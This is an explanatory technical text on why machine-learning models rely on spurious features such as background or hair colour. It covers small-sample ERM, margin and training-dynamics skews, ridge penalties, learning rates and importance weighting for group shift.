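The bound applies only to the source distribution, because Hoeffding's inequality compares an average with its own mean, and the mean loss of examples drawn from the source is the source risk. For the hair rule from the earlier example, with an empirical risk of 5% on 5,000 photographs, the bound correctly limits source risk to about 8.3%, but the target risk is 50%. A bound on target risk would also have to include the shift gap.

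### Why ERM is unreliable with few examples

Wang and colleagues call the unreliability of empirical risk minimization the core issue in learning from few examples. Their argument relies on estimation error, which generally shrinks as the sample grows. With few examples, empirical risk can be a poor guide to expected risk, and the selected rule may fit chance patterns in the sample.

In the example with 10 photographs, the best available rule has a risk of 10%, and any irrelevant feature has a risk of 50%. ERM selects an irrelevant feature in 60% to 95% of samples, depending on how it breaks ties, so the estimation error is between 24 and 38 percentage points.

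A smaller set of rules would reduce this error, but it might not contain a good rule. Wang and colleagues point out that real problems usually need a large set, because simple models such as linear classifiers often cannot represent the answer. They conclude that developers have to supply prior knowledge, as additional data, restrictions on the set of rules, or a better way of searching it.

Excluding rules lowers the bound, whichever rules they are. If prior knowledge reduces 1,000 rules to 10, the bound at 50 examples falls from 0.33 to 0.24, the same effect as adding about 38 photographs. But which rules are excluded can matter more than how many. Knowing that hair colour is irrelevant removes the hair rule and its shift gap. A preference for simple rules also shrinks the set, but it may keep the hair rule, which is simple.

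### Features that help only with enough data

A feature can also do harm in a small sample even if it doesn't match the labels by chance. *From Channel Bias to Feature Redundancy* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) studied networks that were trained on a large image collection and then had to distinguish new categories from a few examples. Each network turns an image into a list of numbers, called feature dimensions, and a small classifier uses these numbers to predict the label.

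In one experiment the network produced 2,048 dimensions and the task was to tell apart five types of aircraft, with one labelled photograph of each. The researchers ranked the dimensions by how well they separate the classes. For two classes with means μ₁ and μ₂ and spreads σ₁ and σ₂, the score of a dimension is

$$\frac{|\mu_1-\mu_2|}{\sigma_1+\sigma_2}$$

They then gradually removed the lowest-ranked dimensions. The error kept falling until about 110 remained, roughly 5% of the total, so most dimensions were harmful in this task. When they also adjusted the network to the new task, the error was lowest with about 255 dimensions. Even 1% of the dimensions gave about the same accuracy as all of them.

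In a simulation with two features, the first has class means of −1 and 1 and a standard deviation of 0.6, while the second has class means of −10 and 10 and a standard deviation of 10. A classifier using only the second feature could label about 84% of cases correctly, but that feature's values vary widely. With one training example per class, the two examples differ mostly in the second feature, so the classifier relies on it too heavily.

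| Examples per class | Classifier | Accuracy with the first feature | Accuracy with both features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Either | 90.8% | 75.9% |
| 500 | Linear classifier | 95.2% | 97.4% |
| 500 | Nearest class average | 95.2% | 84.4% |

With 500 examples per class, the linear classifier can estimate how much each feature varies and give the second feature a suitable weight. The nearest-average classifier assigns each case to the class with the nearest average and ignores the spread, so more data do not solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues saw the same difference on photographs of traffic signs. The harm from extra dimensions disappeared for the linear classifier after dozens of examples per class, but for the nearest-average classifier it weakened and then levelled off.

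They also prove that an additional feature eventually helps a linear classifier. Their bound on the change in error is a fixed negative term, which is the benefit of the new feature, plus 9√(ln n / n). In the simulation the benefit is about 2.2 percentage points, so the theorem guarantees an improvement only with at least about 2.5 million examples per class. The feature already reduces error in the experiment at 500 examples per class, so the theorem is right that the feature eventually helps but is little help in estimating how much data a developer needs.

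More than 85% of the dimensions were among the ten most useful for at least one pair of aircraft types, so these results do not mean that most dimensions are task-irrelevant. A developer also could not simply delete the harmful ones, because the ranking used class means and spreads from the full dataset. When the researchers estimated the scores from the few training examples instead, they could not reliably identify which dimensions to remove.

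In their review of big data, Fan and colleagues describe a related effect they call noise accumulation. They simulated two classes with 100 examples each and 1,000 features, of which only the first 10 differed between the classes. A projection of the best 2 or 40 features onto two axes separated the classes well. With 200 features, the accumulated noise outweighed the signal.

### Too few counterexamples

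Small samples also make it harder to detect a spurious feature that selection has created. A model can learn that hair colour is unreliable only from photographs in which hair colour and label disagree. If they agree in 95% of source cases, a sample of 40 photographs contains two counterexamples on average, but the probability that it contains none is

$$0.95^{40}\approx 0.13$$

In that case the hair rule makes no training mistakes, so even a perfect expression rule cannot have a lower empirical risk. A developer needs 59 photographs to have a 95% chance of including at least one counterexample.

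The problem is worse for the two minority groups taken separately, since each makes up only 2.5% of the source. A sample of 40 has about a 60% chance of missing at least one of them. The developer then cannot estimate the model's accuracy on a missing group, let alone improve it.

A larger sample from the same source contains more counterexamples to the hair rule, but their share remains 5%. The extra data help if the core feature is perfectly predictive, because a single counterexample then gives the expression rule a lower empirical risk than the hair rule. If the expression rule is wrong in 10% of cases, as in the earlier example, more data make the outcome worse. With 40 photographs, the expression rule makes fewer training mistakes than the hair rule in about 14% of samples, through luck. With 400, this happens in well under 1% of samples, because the hair rule is more accurate on the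 source.

### How label noise weakens the counterexamples

Wrong labels make counterexamples less useful. Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, analyse this for a linear classifier that has more features than training examples. Some features are core, some are spurious, and thousands are irrelevant random noise. There are so many noise features that the classifier can use them to memorise individual examples. It can therefore reach zero training error by using either the core or the spurious features and memorising the examples those features get wrong.

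Suppose the spurious feature agrees with the true label in a fraction γ of cases, and a random fraction η of the labels is then flipped. The core features are always right about the true label, so they disagree with the recorded label in a fraction η of cases. The spurious feature disagrees with it in a fraction

$$\gamma\eta+(1-\gamma)(1-\eta)=\eta+(1-\gamma)(1-2\eta)$$

On average, a classifier that relies on the spurious feature therefore has to memorise n(1 − γ)(1 − 2η) more examples than one that relies on the core features. With 40 examples and γ = 0.95, the difference is two examples if all labels are right (η = 0) and one if a quarter are wrong (η = 0.25).

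The number matters because gradient descent, the usual training method, tends towards the solution with the smallest weights among those that fit the data. Memorising an example adds to the weights. Qiao and Low assume that core features usually need larger weights than spurious ones, because they are harder to learn. Write w_core and w_spur for the weights that the two classifiers put on their main features, and C for the average cost of memorising an example. Their theorem states that the spurious classifier has the smaller total weights, with high probability, if

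$$\|w_{\text{core}}\|^2-\|w_{\text{spur}}\|^2\ge n(1-\gamma)(1-2\eta)C$$

The left side is what the classifier saves by using the spurious feature, and the right side is the penalty for the additional memorising. A stronger spurious correlation or more label noise lowers the penalty and favours the spurious solution. A larger sample raises the penalty.

Their simulation is consistent with this. It used 1,000 examples, a spurious feature that matched the label in 99% of them, and 3,000 noise features. Without label noise, the classifier was almost perfect on the minority groups. As the researchers added label noise, its error rose much more on the minority groups than on the majority groups. A larger sample reduced both errors.

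The benefit of larger samples depends on the spurious feature predicting the recorded labels no better than the core features do. Qiao and Low suggest that imperfect core features can count as a form of label noise, but in their model the flipped labels make both kinds of feature less predictive, so this condition always holds. In the hair example, the spurious feature predicts the label correctly 95% of the time, compared with 90% for the core features, so a larger sample does not help.

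Evidence from real images is less clear. Flipping 10% of the training labels reduced the worst-group accuracy of ERM from 86.7% to 61.4% on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds on artificial backgrounds, and from 88.1% to 63.1% on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity portraits. (The baselines are high because ERM used group labels here to weight the groups equally.) Without the accuracy on the other groups, we cannot tell whether label noise lowered accuracy more for the minority groups.

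Four alternative training methods did not solve the problem either. With noisy labels, their accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds was between 56.9% and 61.9%, about the same as ERM. Some had clearly beaten ERM on artificially coloured digits, where the spurious feature was much easier to learn. Qiao and Low suspect that networks pretrained on other images need fewer training steps and so memorise less. *A Language Anchor-Guided Method for Robust Noisy Domain Generalization* (2025) likewise states that such methods generally do not outperform ERM when labels are noisy.

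### What a larger sample removes

Chance correlations shrink as the sample grows, while correlations due to selection approach their value in the source distribution. If hair colour agrees with a balanced label in 95% of cases, their correlation stays at about 0.90 however large the sample gets.

| Examples | Largest chance correlation among 1,000 irrelevant features | Correlation of hair colour and label due to selection |
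|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.37 | about 0.90 |
| 10,000 | 0.037 | about 0.90 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0037 | about 0.90 |

New data from the same source can distinguish the two. Fan and colleagues (2010) split a dataset at random, select features on one half and re-estimate their effects on the other. A feature that correlated with the response by chance in the first half is very unlikely to do so again in the second. In the coin-flip example, a rule that fits 10 photographs by chance fits 10 new ones with probability 1/1,024. The hair rule would pass this test because both halves come from data selected in the same way.

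In another test, Fan and colleagues shuffled data from 148 samples from patients with prostate cancer. They first predicted the activity of one gene from 12,718 others and checked whether the remaining errors still correlated with any of the predictors. To measure how much correlation chance alone would produce, they then randomly reassigned the predictor values among the samples, which breaks any real relation. The original data contained more strong correlations than the shuffled data, so some of them were real, though unintended, and not due to chance.

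A correlation that passes a shuffling test is probably real in the source, but it may still be absent from the target. A large sample can even make new spurious features learnable. Suppose selection makes an irrelevant feature agree with the label in 52% of cases instead of 50%, a correlation of 0.04. With 100 examples and 1,000 irrelevant features, the largest chance correlation is 0.37, so this feature is practically impossible to find. With a million examples, its correlation is about ten times the largest chance correlation, and a model trained only to reduce empirical risk can learn it.

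## Why do models use a spurious feature when a reliable one is available?

In the earlier face example, ERM selects the hair rule because the expression rule makes more mistakes on the source. Core features are often much more reliable than expression is in that example. An animal's shape is enough to tell a cow from a camel, yet networks trained on photographs of the two still rely on the background. In such cases, many models fit the training data perfectly, and the training procedure determines which one a developer gets.

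### Noisy core features

When the core feature is noisy, a spurious feature can add real information on the source. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, describe this case with two numerical features. The label y is 1 or −1. In the source, the core feature x_c varies normally around y with standard deviation σ_c, and the spurious feature x_s varies independently around y with standard deviation σ_s. The most accurate classifier on the source then predicts the sign of

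$$\frac{x_c}{\sigma_c^2}+\frac{x_s}{\sigma_s^2}$$

(The paper prints σ instead of σ² in the denominators, which doesn't affect the argument.)

Suppose σ_c is 1 and σ_s is 2. On the source, a classifier that uses only the core feature has 84.1% accuracy, and one that uses both features has 86.8%, so ERM with enough source data selects the second. If the spurious feature has no relation to the label in the target, that classifier's accuracy drops to 80.9%, while the core feature alone still gives 84.1%.

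As σ_c approaches zero, the core feature comes to determine the label, and the best classifier ignores the spurious feature. This explanation therefore cannot account for models that use the spurious feature when the core feature is fully predictive.

### Fully predictive core features

Nagarajan and colleagues study that case using a class of "easy-to-learn" tasks. In these tasks, the core features fully determine the label and have the same distribution in the source (training) and target data. Among examples with the same label, the core features are independent of the spurious feature. The spurious feature takes only two values in training and is a separate part of the input, so a model can ignore it by giving it a weight of zero.

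Linear classifiers still fail on such tasks. In one experiment, researchers trained linear classifiers to separate the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9 in the MNIST dataset. The researchers turned each image into 50,000 random features, enough for a linear classifier to separate the classes perfectly. They then added one spurious number that matched the label in a fraction p of the training images and in none of the test images. As p rose from 0.5 to 1, test accuracy fell steadily.

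Training error cannot explain this, because a classifier that ignores the spurious number also has a training error of zero. The explanation lies in which perfect classifier the training procedure prefers. On data that a linear classifier can separate, gradient descent with the usual losses tends towards the maximum-margin classifier. This is the classifier with the smallest weights, measured by their Euclidean norm, for which every training example satisfies

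$$y\,(w\cdot x+b)\ge 1$$

The left side is the example's margin, which is positive if the prediction is right.

A preference for small weights does not by itself favour spurious features. Suppose the core feature equals the label y, and the spurious feature is 1 or −1 and matches y in most examples. If the model gives these features weights w_c and w_s, a margin of at least 1 requires w_c + w_s ≥ 1 on the matching examples and w_c − w_s ≥ 1 on the others. Any nonzero w_s means that w_c must exceed 1 to meet both conditions. The smallest solution is therefore w_c = 1 and w_s = 0, even if 99% of the examples match.

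### Geometric skew

Unlike this four-point dataset, real data can require larger weights as the sample grows. Nagarajan and colleagues found this when they fitted maximum-margin classifiers to the core features of MNIST and CIFAR-10 (a set of small photographs in ten classes). They do not explain why, but suspect that larger samples contain more of the rare, difficult examples.

Fitting the minority groups alone therefore takes smaller weights than fitting the whole dataset. Nagarajan and colleagues call this difference a geometric skew. Let w_all be the smallest weight vector that uses only core features and gives every example a margin of at least 1. Let w_min be the smallest one that does the same for the minority-group examples alone.

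Suppose w_all has a norm of 25 and w_min has a norm of 1, and suppose w_min also puts the majority examples on the right side, if only barely. A classifier can then fit everything in two ways:

- It can use only core features, which requires a norm of 25.
- It can give the spurious feature a weight of 1 and use 2·w_min for the core features. Majority examples get a margin of at least 1 from the spurious feature. Minority examples lose 1 from the spurious feature but gain 2 from the core features, so they also have a margin of at least 1. The total norm is √(2² + 1²), or about 2.24.

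The spurious solution has a much smaller norm, so the maximum-margin classifier has a norm of at most 2.24. This sets a minimum for w_s, the weight it gives the spurious feature. The core features have to supply a margin of at least 1 − w_s on every example, which takes a norm of at least 25(1 − w_s). Hence 25(1 − w_s) ≤ 2.24, so w_s is at least 0.91.

The general theorem, leaving out some small constants, states that

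$$1-2\sqrt{\frac{\|w_{\min}\|}{\|w_{\text{all}}\|}}\;\le\; w_s\;\le\;\frac{\|w_{\text{all}}\|}{\|w_{\min}\|}-1$$

In the example, the ratio of the norms is 1/25, so the lower bound is 1 − 2√0.04 = 0.6. This is looser than 0.91 because the published statement uses the ratio where the proof gives its square. A weight of 0.6 is enough to cause mistakes. When the spurious feature switches from the matching to the mismatching value, the margin falls by twice the weight, so an example with a margin of 1 ends up at −0.2.

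The upper bound is 24 in this example, which is too high to be useful. It becomes informative when the ratio is close to 1, which happens when the spurious feature matches the label only slightly more often than not. At a ratio of 0.9, the spurious weight can be at most 0.11. For ratios between about 0.25 and 0.5, neither bound is very informative.

The theorem covers linear classifiers, but Nagarajan and colleagues found similar failures in ResNets, a common type of image network. In one test, they added a coloured line to CIFAR-10 images, and the line's colour matched the class in half of the training images. Accuracy dropped by roughly 10% or more when this correlation changed.

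Another test used photographs of cats and dogs. Almost all training images had a blue tint, and about 20 of 18,000 had a green one, regardless of the animal. When all test images were green, accuracy dropped by about 20% or more. The spurious feature was the difference between two colour channels. Each image was split between a blue and a green channel, and subtracting the green channel from the blue one leaves a normal copy of the photograph in blue images and a negative in green ones. A classifier that uses this difference is right for nearly all training images and wrong for green ones. The drop was smaller when 10% of the training images were green. A search for objects or colours that occur with a label would have missed this feature.

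### Statistical skew

Gradient descent approaches the maximum-margin classifier very slowly, and developers stop it long before it gets there. So the spurious correlation can affect the trained classifier even without a geometric skew. Nagarajan and colleagues call this cause a statistical skew.

In the four-point dataset, all weights start at zero and every example has the same loss, so each example contributes equally to the first step. If the spurious feature matches the label in a fraction p of examples, this step increases the spurious weight by p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 times as much as the core weight. When p is 95%, the spurious weight grows 90% as much as the core weight.

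For the exponential loss, which behaves much like the usual logistic loss, there is an exact solution. After training time t (the step size times the number of steps), the weights satisfy

$$w_c+w_s=\ln(1+2pt),\qquad w_c-w_s=\ln\big(1+2(1-p)t\big)$$

The formulas give these ratios of spurious to core weight:

| Training time t | p = 0.6 | p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.37 |
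| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

The spurious weight levels off at ½ ln(p/(1 − p)), about 1.47 for p = 0.95, while the core weight keeps growing roughly as ln t, where t is training time. The ratio of spurious to core weight therefore falls only as 1/ln t. With a step size of 0.001, reaching t = 100 takes 100,000 steps. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that the 1/ln t rate holds for every easy-to-learn task without a geometric skew, and that a stronger spurious correlation makes the ratio larger.

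Relying on a spurious feature does not always lead to mistakes. In the four-point dataset, the core weight is always larger than the spurious weight, so the classifier is still correct if the correlation reverses. It fails only if the spurious feature also takes larger values than in training. When the spurious weight is 0.18 times the core weight, those values would have to be more than five times as large.

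To isolate the effect of statistical skew on neural networks, the researchers built two training sets from the same images. The control set contained each image twice, once with a spurious feature that matched its label and once with one that didn't. In the other set, they duplicated the matching copies until they outnumbered the mismatching ones ten to one. Duplicates don't change which classifier has the maximum margin, so any difference in how much the networks rely on the spurious feature has to come from the training process.

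The experiment used a fully connected network on MNIST and a ResNet on CIFAR-10. The tests varied both the strength of the spurious feature and its correlation with the label. In both tasks, the network trained on the duplicated data was less robust. This is good evidence that the imbalance itself matters, even when the training set contains every mismatching image that a balanced set would.

For linear classifiers on easy-to-learn tasks, the theorems also show that the classifier does not rely on the spurious feature when both skews are absent. Nagarajan and colleagues do not extend this result to harder tasks or deep networks. In one of their counterexamples, core and spurious features share an input channel. They added a line to one colour channel of every CIFAR-10 image, whatever its class, and brightened the line at test time. Accuracy dropped by about 27% or more, but not when they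 had first erased the rest of the image from that channel.

### Simplicity bias

The spurious feature is often easier to learn than the core feature, though neither skew requires it to be. A patch of green takes less computation to detect than the outline of a cow. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), Shah, Tamuly and colleagues describe how networks tend to rely on simple features even when more complex ones are more informative. They measure a feature's complexity by the number of straight segments needed to separate the classes with it. Such accounts usually assume that both features predict the training labels perfectly, so ERM does not favor either one.

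Straight segments are hard to count in photographs, but *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) uses a statistical measure of simplicity instead. A plain blue background is simple by this measure because its pixels vary together, so a single direction accounts for much of the variation between images. This means the background's covariance matrix has one eigenvalue much larger than the rest.

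They tested this on CIFAR-10 photographs of boats and trucks. Before training a regression model, they transformed the backgrounds so that their variation was spread more evenly over many directions. The more evenly they spread it, the less the model relied on the background. The model's error on ordinary test images rose, because the background had been helping it on those images.

In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) blame the training loss. Cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the right label. Gradient descent with this loss tends to maximise the margin. According to *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues, 2025), Puli's team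 argues that maximising the margin inevitably leads to the use of spurious features, and proposes losses that favour equal margins for all examples.

"Inevitably" is too strong for linear classifiers in general, because the maximum-margin classifier ignores the spurious feature in the four-point dataset. The argument needs a further condition on the data, such as a geometric skew. With one, it agrees with the theorem of Nagarajan and colleagues that a preference for large margins can make a model use a spurious feature even when a core feature predicts the label perfectly.

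### Harmless spurious features

If networks prefer simple features, they should ignore a spurious feature that is harder to learn than the core feature. Murali and colleagues tested this with images whose bottom half was the core feature and whose top half was the spurious feature. Each half came from one of two classes, such as a coat or a dress, and both halves matched the label in every training image.

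The researchers measured difficulty by prediction depth. At each layer of a network, a simple classifier compares the image with training images and predicts its label. Prediction depth is the layer after which the prediction stops changing, so easy images have a low depth. To test what a trained ResNet-18 had learned, they blanked out the top half of each image and measured the network's accuracy.

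| Spurious half (mean depth) | Core half (mean depth) | Accuracy with the core half only |
|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane or car (6.8) | Coat or dress (3.9) | 99.0% |
| Digit 0 or 1 (2.2) | Coat or dress (3.9) | 50.8% |
| Aeroplane or car (6.8) | Japanese character (5.0) | 98.3% |
| Digit 0 or 1 (2.2) | Japanese character (5.0) | 50.5% |
| Aeroplane or car (6.8) | Digit 0 or 1 (2.2) | 99.5% |
| White patch on a character (1.1) | Digit 0 or 1 (2.2) | 68.8% |

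When the spurious half was harder, the networks classified the core half almost perfectly. When the spurious half was easier, they did little better than guessing, except in the white-patch case, where accuracy had a standard deviation of 20 points across the four runs.

All of these networks had at least 98.9% accuracy on ordinary validation images. The spurious correlation was perfect every time, so its strength can't explain why half of the spurious features did no harm. The core halves in this experiment were also almost perfectly predictive. If the core feature were noisier, even a difficult spurious feature could lower the training error, so a network might learn it.

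How easy a feature is to learn depends on the model. Murali and colleagues give the example of a white patch in the left corner of images of even digits and the right corner of images of odd digits. This spurious feature is harmful to a fully connected network, which can learn to use the patch's position, but harmless to a Deep Sets model, which cannot because it processes pieces of the image without regard to their position.

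### The ridge trade-off

Developers often deal with small samples by penalising large weights. Ridge regression, for example, chooses the weights of a linear model to minimise the average squared error plus λ times the sum of the squared weights. The penalty makes the model less sensitive to noise in the sample, but it can also make the model rely more on spurious features.

Bombari and Mondelli measure reliance by a covariance. Write c for the core part of an input, s for its spurious part, y for its label and c̃ for the core part of an unrelated input. Their measure for a model f is

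$$\mathcal{C}=\operatorname{Cov}\big(f(\tilde c,s),\,y\big)$$

If we replace the boat in a photograph with a random object but keep the blue water, and the model's output still varies with the original label, the model must be using the background. For a model that ignores this spurious part of the image, the covariance between output and original label is zero.

In their analysis the label is a linear function of the core part plus random noise. The spurious part correlates with the core part but adds no information once the core part is known. (In the example with two noisy features, it did add information.) Without a penalty, the fitted weights are

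$$\hat\theta=\theta^*+(Z^\top Z)^{-1}Z^\top\varepsilon$$

where Z contains the training inputs, ε is the label noise and θ\* are the true weights, which are zero for every spurious feature. The noise term averages to zero, so the expected reliance is zero too. This requires ZᵀZ to be invertible, which is possible only with at least as many examples as features.

Adding a penalty changes the result. Suppose a core feature and a spurious feature each have a variance of 1, their correlation is 0.9 in the source data, and their true weights are 1 and 0. The two features are independent in the target data. With unlimited source data, ridge regression gives the following results, where "added risk" is the increase in expected squared error compared with the true weights.

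| Penalty λ | Core weight | Spurious weight | Reliance 𝒞 | Added source risk | Added target risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.72 | 0.84 |

The penalty applies to squared weights, so dividing the weight between two correlated features gives a smaller penalty than putting all of it on one. This adds little risk on the source, where the features are nearly interchangeable. On the target, a penalty of 0.1 adds about eight times as much risk as on the source. Very large penalties reduce reliance on the spurious feature again, but only because they shrink all of the model's outputs.

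The best penalty is zero with unlimited data, but with a finite sample some penalty usually lowers the source risk because it suppresses noise. Bombari and Mondelli prove that, under certain conditions, the penalty with the lowest source risk lies in the range where reliance on the spurious features still increases with the penalty. A developer who tunes λ on validation data from the source will therefore choose a model with some reliance on these features, which a slightly smaller penalty would have reduced.

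The conditions include a sample that is large relative to the number of features, and the requirement can be severe. If the features come in pairs like the one above and the label noise has a variance of 1, the theorem needs about 4,200 examples per feature. It therefore does not cover small samples. But another part of their analysis does apply when the numbers of examples and features are comparable and both are large. It shows that ridge regression on a finite sample relies on spurious features as if it had unlimited data and a larger penalty τ, which solves

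$$1-\frac{\lambda}{\tau}=\frac{1}{n}\operatorname{tr}\big((\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\Sigma\big)$$

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the features. For many pairs like the one above, a penalty of 0.1 acts like a penalty of 0.15 if there are twice as many examples as features, and like 0.70 if there are half as many examples as features. In the second case, τ stays at about 0.44 even as λ approaches zero. The table shows that reliance is highest there.

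Removing the penalty is therefore not safe when a dataset has fewer examples than features. Increasing it is not safe either, and a developer cannot use source validation data to find the best value for the target. The developer needs examples in which the spurious correlation is absent or reversed, or prior knowledge of which features to exclude.

### More parameters than examples

Modern networks are often overparameterised, meaning they have many more parameters than training examples. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues found in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) that this can increase a model's reliance on spurious features, even when developers give extra weight in training to minority groups, the examples where the spurious feature points to the wrong label. A large model can use the spurious feature for most examples and memorise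 the few exceptions. Qiao and Low's analysis of label noise describes the same behaviour. Nagarajan and colleagues point out that the theoretical example in the 2020 paper relies on a core feature that only partly predicts the label.

Later work has made the role of model size clearer. Bombari and Mondelli studied a network that first computes p random nonlinear functions of the input and then fits a linear model to them by plain ERM. When p is much larger than the number of examples n, its predictions approach those of ridge regression on the original input, with a penalty of

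$$\tilde\lambda=\frac{D}{n}\,\frac{\tilde\mu^2}{\mu_1^2}+\frac{D}{p}\,\frac{\lambda}{\mu_1^2}$$

D is the number of input features, and μ₁² and μ̃² measure how much of the nonlinear function is linear and how much is not. Even if the developer sets λ to zero, the first term remains, so the network relies on spurious features as it would with a penalty. In a simulation with 800 input features and 2,000 examples, this built-in penalty was about 0.05 for the common tanh function, and the network relied on the spurious features. For an almost linear function, the penalty was about a tenth of that, and reliance was close to zero.

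The first term is inversely proportional to the sample size, so a tenth of the data means ten times the penalty. The term does not contain p, so once such a network is wide enough, making it wider should not increase its reliance on the spurious feature. The result applies only to networks whose first layer stays random, which excludes nearly all networks in practical use.

In fully trained networks, the effect of size depends on the learning rate, which scales each gradient step. Barsbey and colleagues trained several networks until they classified every training image correctly, then tested them on images in which the spurious feature was unrelated to the label. In Colored MNIST, the spurious feature is the colour of the digit. In Double MNIST, each image contains two digits, and the brighter one is spurious. In both datasets, the spurious feature matches the label in 97.5% of training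 images. The table gives the lowest and highest test accuracy across learning rates.

| Network | Colored MNIST | Double MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 72.7–76.1% | 69.3–72.5% |
| ResNet-18 | 68.3–91.5% | 85.4–95.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 55.7–86.4% | 42.0–95.7% |
| Wide ResNet-101 | 61.6–85.3% | 43.1–96.1% |

The two largest networks did much worse than ResNet-18 at an unsuitable learning rate, but at the best rate they matched it on Double MNIST and were only somewhat worse on Colored MNIST. Overparameterisation therefore seems to make networks more vulnerable to a poor learning rate, and comparing model sizes at a single rate can be misleading. But the networks also differ in design, so the table does not isolate the effect of the number of parameters.

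### Large learning rates

Accuracy on the unbiased test images generally rose with the learning rate until training became unstable, but the size of the benefit varied. Worst-group accuracy on the CelebA portraits ranged from 40.9% to 48.2% for a Swin Transformer, a more recent type of image network. Accuracy hardly changed (35.2% to 35.4%) for a fully connected network on images that combined digits with photographs.

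Barsbey and colleagues attribute the effect to confident mistakes. Early in training, a network has usually learned the spurious feature but not the core feature, so it gets examples right when the spurious feature matches the label and wrong when it doesn't. A large learning rate makes the weights grow quickly, which makes the network more confident in all its predictions. Cross-entropy penalises confident mistakes heavily and confident correct answers hardly at all.

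Suppose there are two classes, and 2.5% of examples are mismatching. If the network's scores for the two classes differ by 1, a mismatching example has a loss of 1.31 and a matching one 0.31, so the mismatching examples account for about 10% of the total loss. If the scores differ by 5, the losses are 5.01 and 0.007, and the mismatching examples account for 95%. The next gradient steps then mostly correct the mismatching examples. The large learning rate has in effect given more weight to the minority groups, without anyone labelling the groups.

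Consistent with this explanation, the networks in which mismatching examples reached the largest share of the loss during training also had the highest unbiased accuracy. This is a correlation across training runs and does not prove the mechanism. The paper states that it does not have a complete explanation.

Puli and colleagues had suggested a different explanation, in which large steps prevent a network from getting close to the maximum margin and leave it with more equal margins. They reported that average losses on matching and mismatching examples were closer at large learning rates. Barsbey and colleagues found the opposite on their two datasets of digits. On Double MNIST, the average loss on matching examples was about 1% of the average loss on mismatching examples at a low learning rate, and less than 0.001% at a high one.

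Weight penalties also behaved differently in these experiments than in ridge regression. With a large learning rate, adding a penalty on squared weights raised ResNet-18's best accuracy on Colored MNIST from 92.2% to 94.3%. Strong weight decay can also help in training that targets the worst group. The ridge trade-off is a result about linear regression, and these experiments don't support extending it to deep classifiers.

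Barsbey and colleagues recommend comparing any new method against ERM with a large learning rate. On Double MNIST, the learning rate alone changed ResNet-50's accuracy by more than 50 points, so a method could appear to work very well only because the ERM baseline used a low rate. Developers can't use training accuracy to choose the rate, because it was perfect for every network in the table above. They need test images in which the spurious feature does not predict the label.

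## How well do reweighting and worst-group training work?

A training set with a strong spurious correlation usually contains some counterexamples. In the face example, the counterexamples are the 5% of source photographs in the minority groups. They contribute too little to the average loss to stop ERM from selecting the hair rule, but developers who know which photographs they are can give them more influence on training.

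### Importance weighting

Importance weighting multiplies the loss on each training example by the ratio of its probability in the target to its probability in the source:

$$w(x,y)=\frac{P_T(x,y)}{P_S(x,y)}$$

With these weights, the average loss on the source equals the expected risk on the target, as Byrd and Lipton explain in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018):

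$$\mathbb{E}_S[w\,\ell]=\sum_{x,y}P_S(x,y)\,\frac{P_T(x,y)}{P_S(x,y)}\,\ell(f(x),y)=\sum_{x,y}P_T(x,y)\,\ell(f(x),y)=R_T(f)$$

The weighted training loss is therefore an unbiased estimate of target risk for any fixed model. P_S cancels only where it is above zero, so every case that occurs in the target must also be possible in the source.

Nobody knows these probabilities for individual photographs. But if the source and target differ only in each group's share of the data, a photograph's weight is its group's share of the target divided by that group's share of the source.

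| Groups in the face example | Share of source (each) | Share of target (each) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy with dark hair, sad with light hair | 47.5% | 25% | 0.526 |
| Happy with light hair, sad with dark hair | 2.5% | 25% | 10 |

The hair rule is wrong only on the minority groups, so its weighted error is 0.05 × 10, or 50%. This equals its true error on the target distribution. The expression rule is wrong 10% of the time in every group, so its weighted error is 0.95 × 0.526 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 10 × 0.1, or 10%. With these weights and enough data, ERM selects the expression rule.

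The price is a noisier estimate, because a few examples now carry half of the total weight. Statisticians measure the loss of information by the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

If the losses are independent and equally variable, a weighted average of n examples is as precise as a plain average of n_eff examples. For example, if 950 of 1,000 photographs have a weight of 0.526 and the other 50 have a weight of 10, the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to about 5,263. The effective sample size is then 1,000² / 5,263, or about 190. The standard error of the hair rule's estimated risk is 3.6 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for 1,000 photographs from the target.

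When hair agrees with the label in a fraction p of n source cases, the effective sample size is 4p(1 − p)n. At p = 0.99, 1,000 photographs have an effective sample size of about 40.

Weighting also lowers accuracy on the source, where the expression rule is right in 90% of cases and the hair rule in 95%. Many methods that improve worst-group accuracy lose average accuracy, which Shen and Zhao (2025), in *Boosting Test Performance with Importance Sampling*, attribute to this kind of mismatch, since the methods optimise for one distribution and researchers test them on another. In the face example, weighting loses 5 percentage points on the source and gains 40 on the target. Whether that is worthwhile depends on where the model will be used.

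### Missing groups

Suppose the source is 50% happy faces with dark hair, 47.5% sad faces with light hair and 2.5% sad faces with dark hair, with no happy faces with light hair. The weight of the missing group would be 0.25 divided by zero, which is undefined, so the developer can only weight the other three groups.

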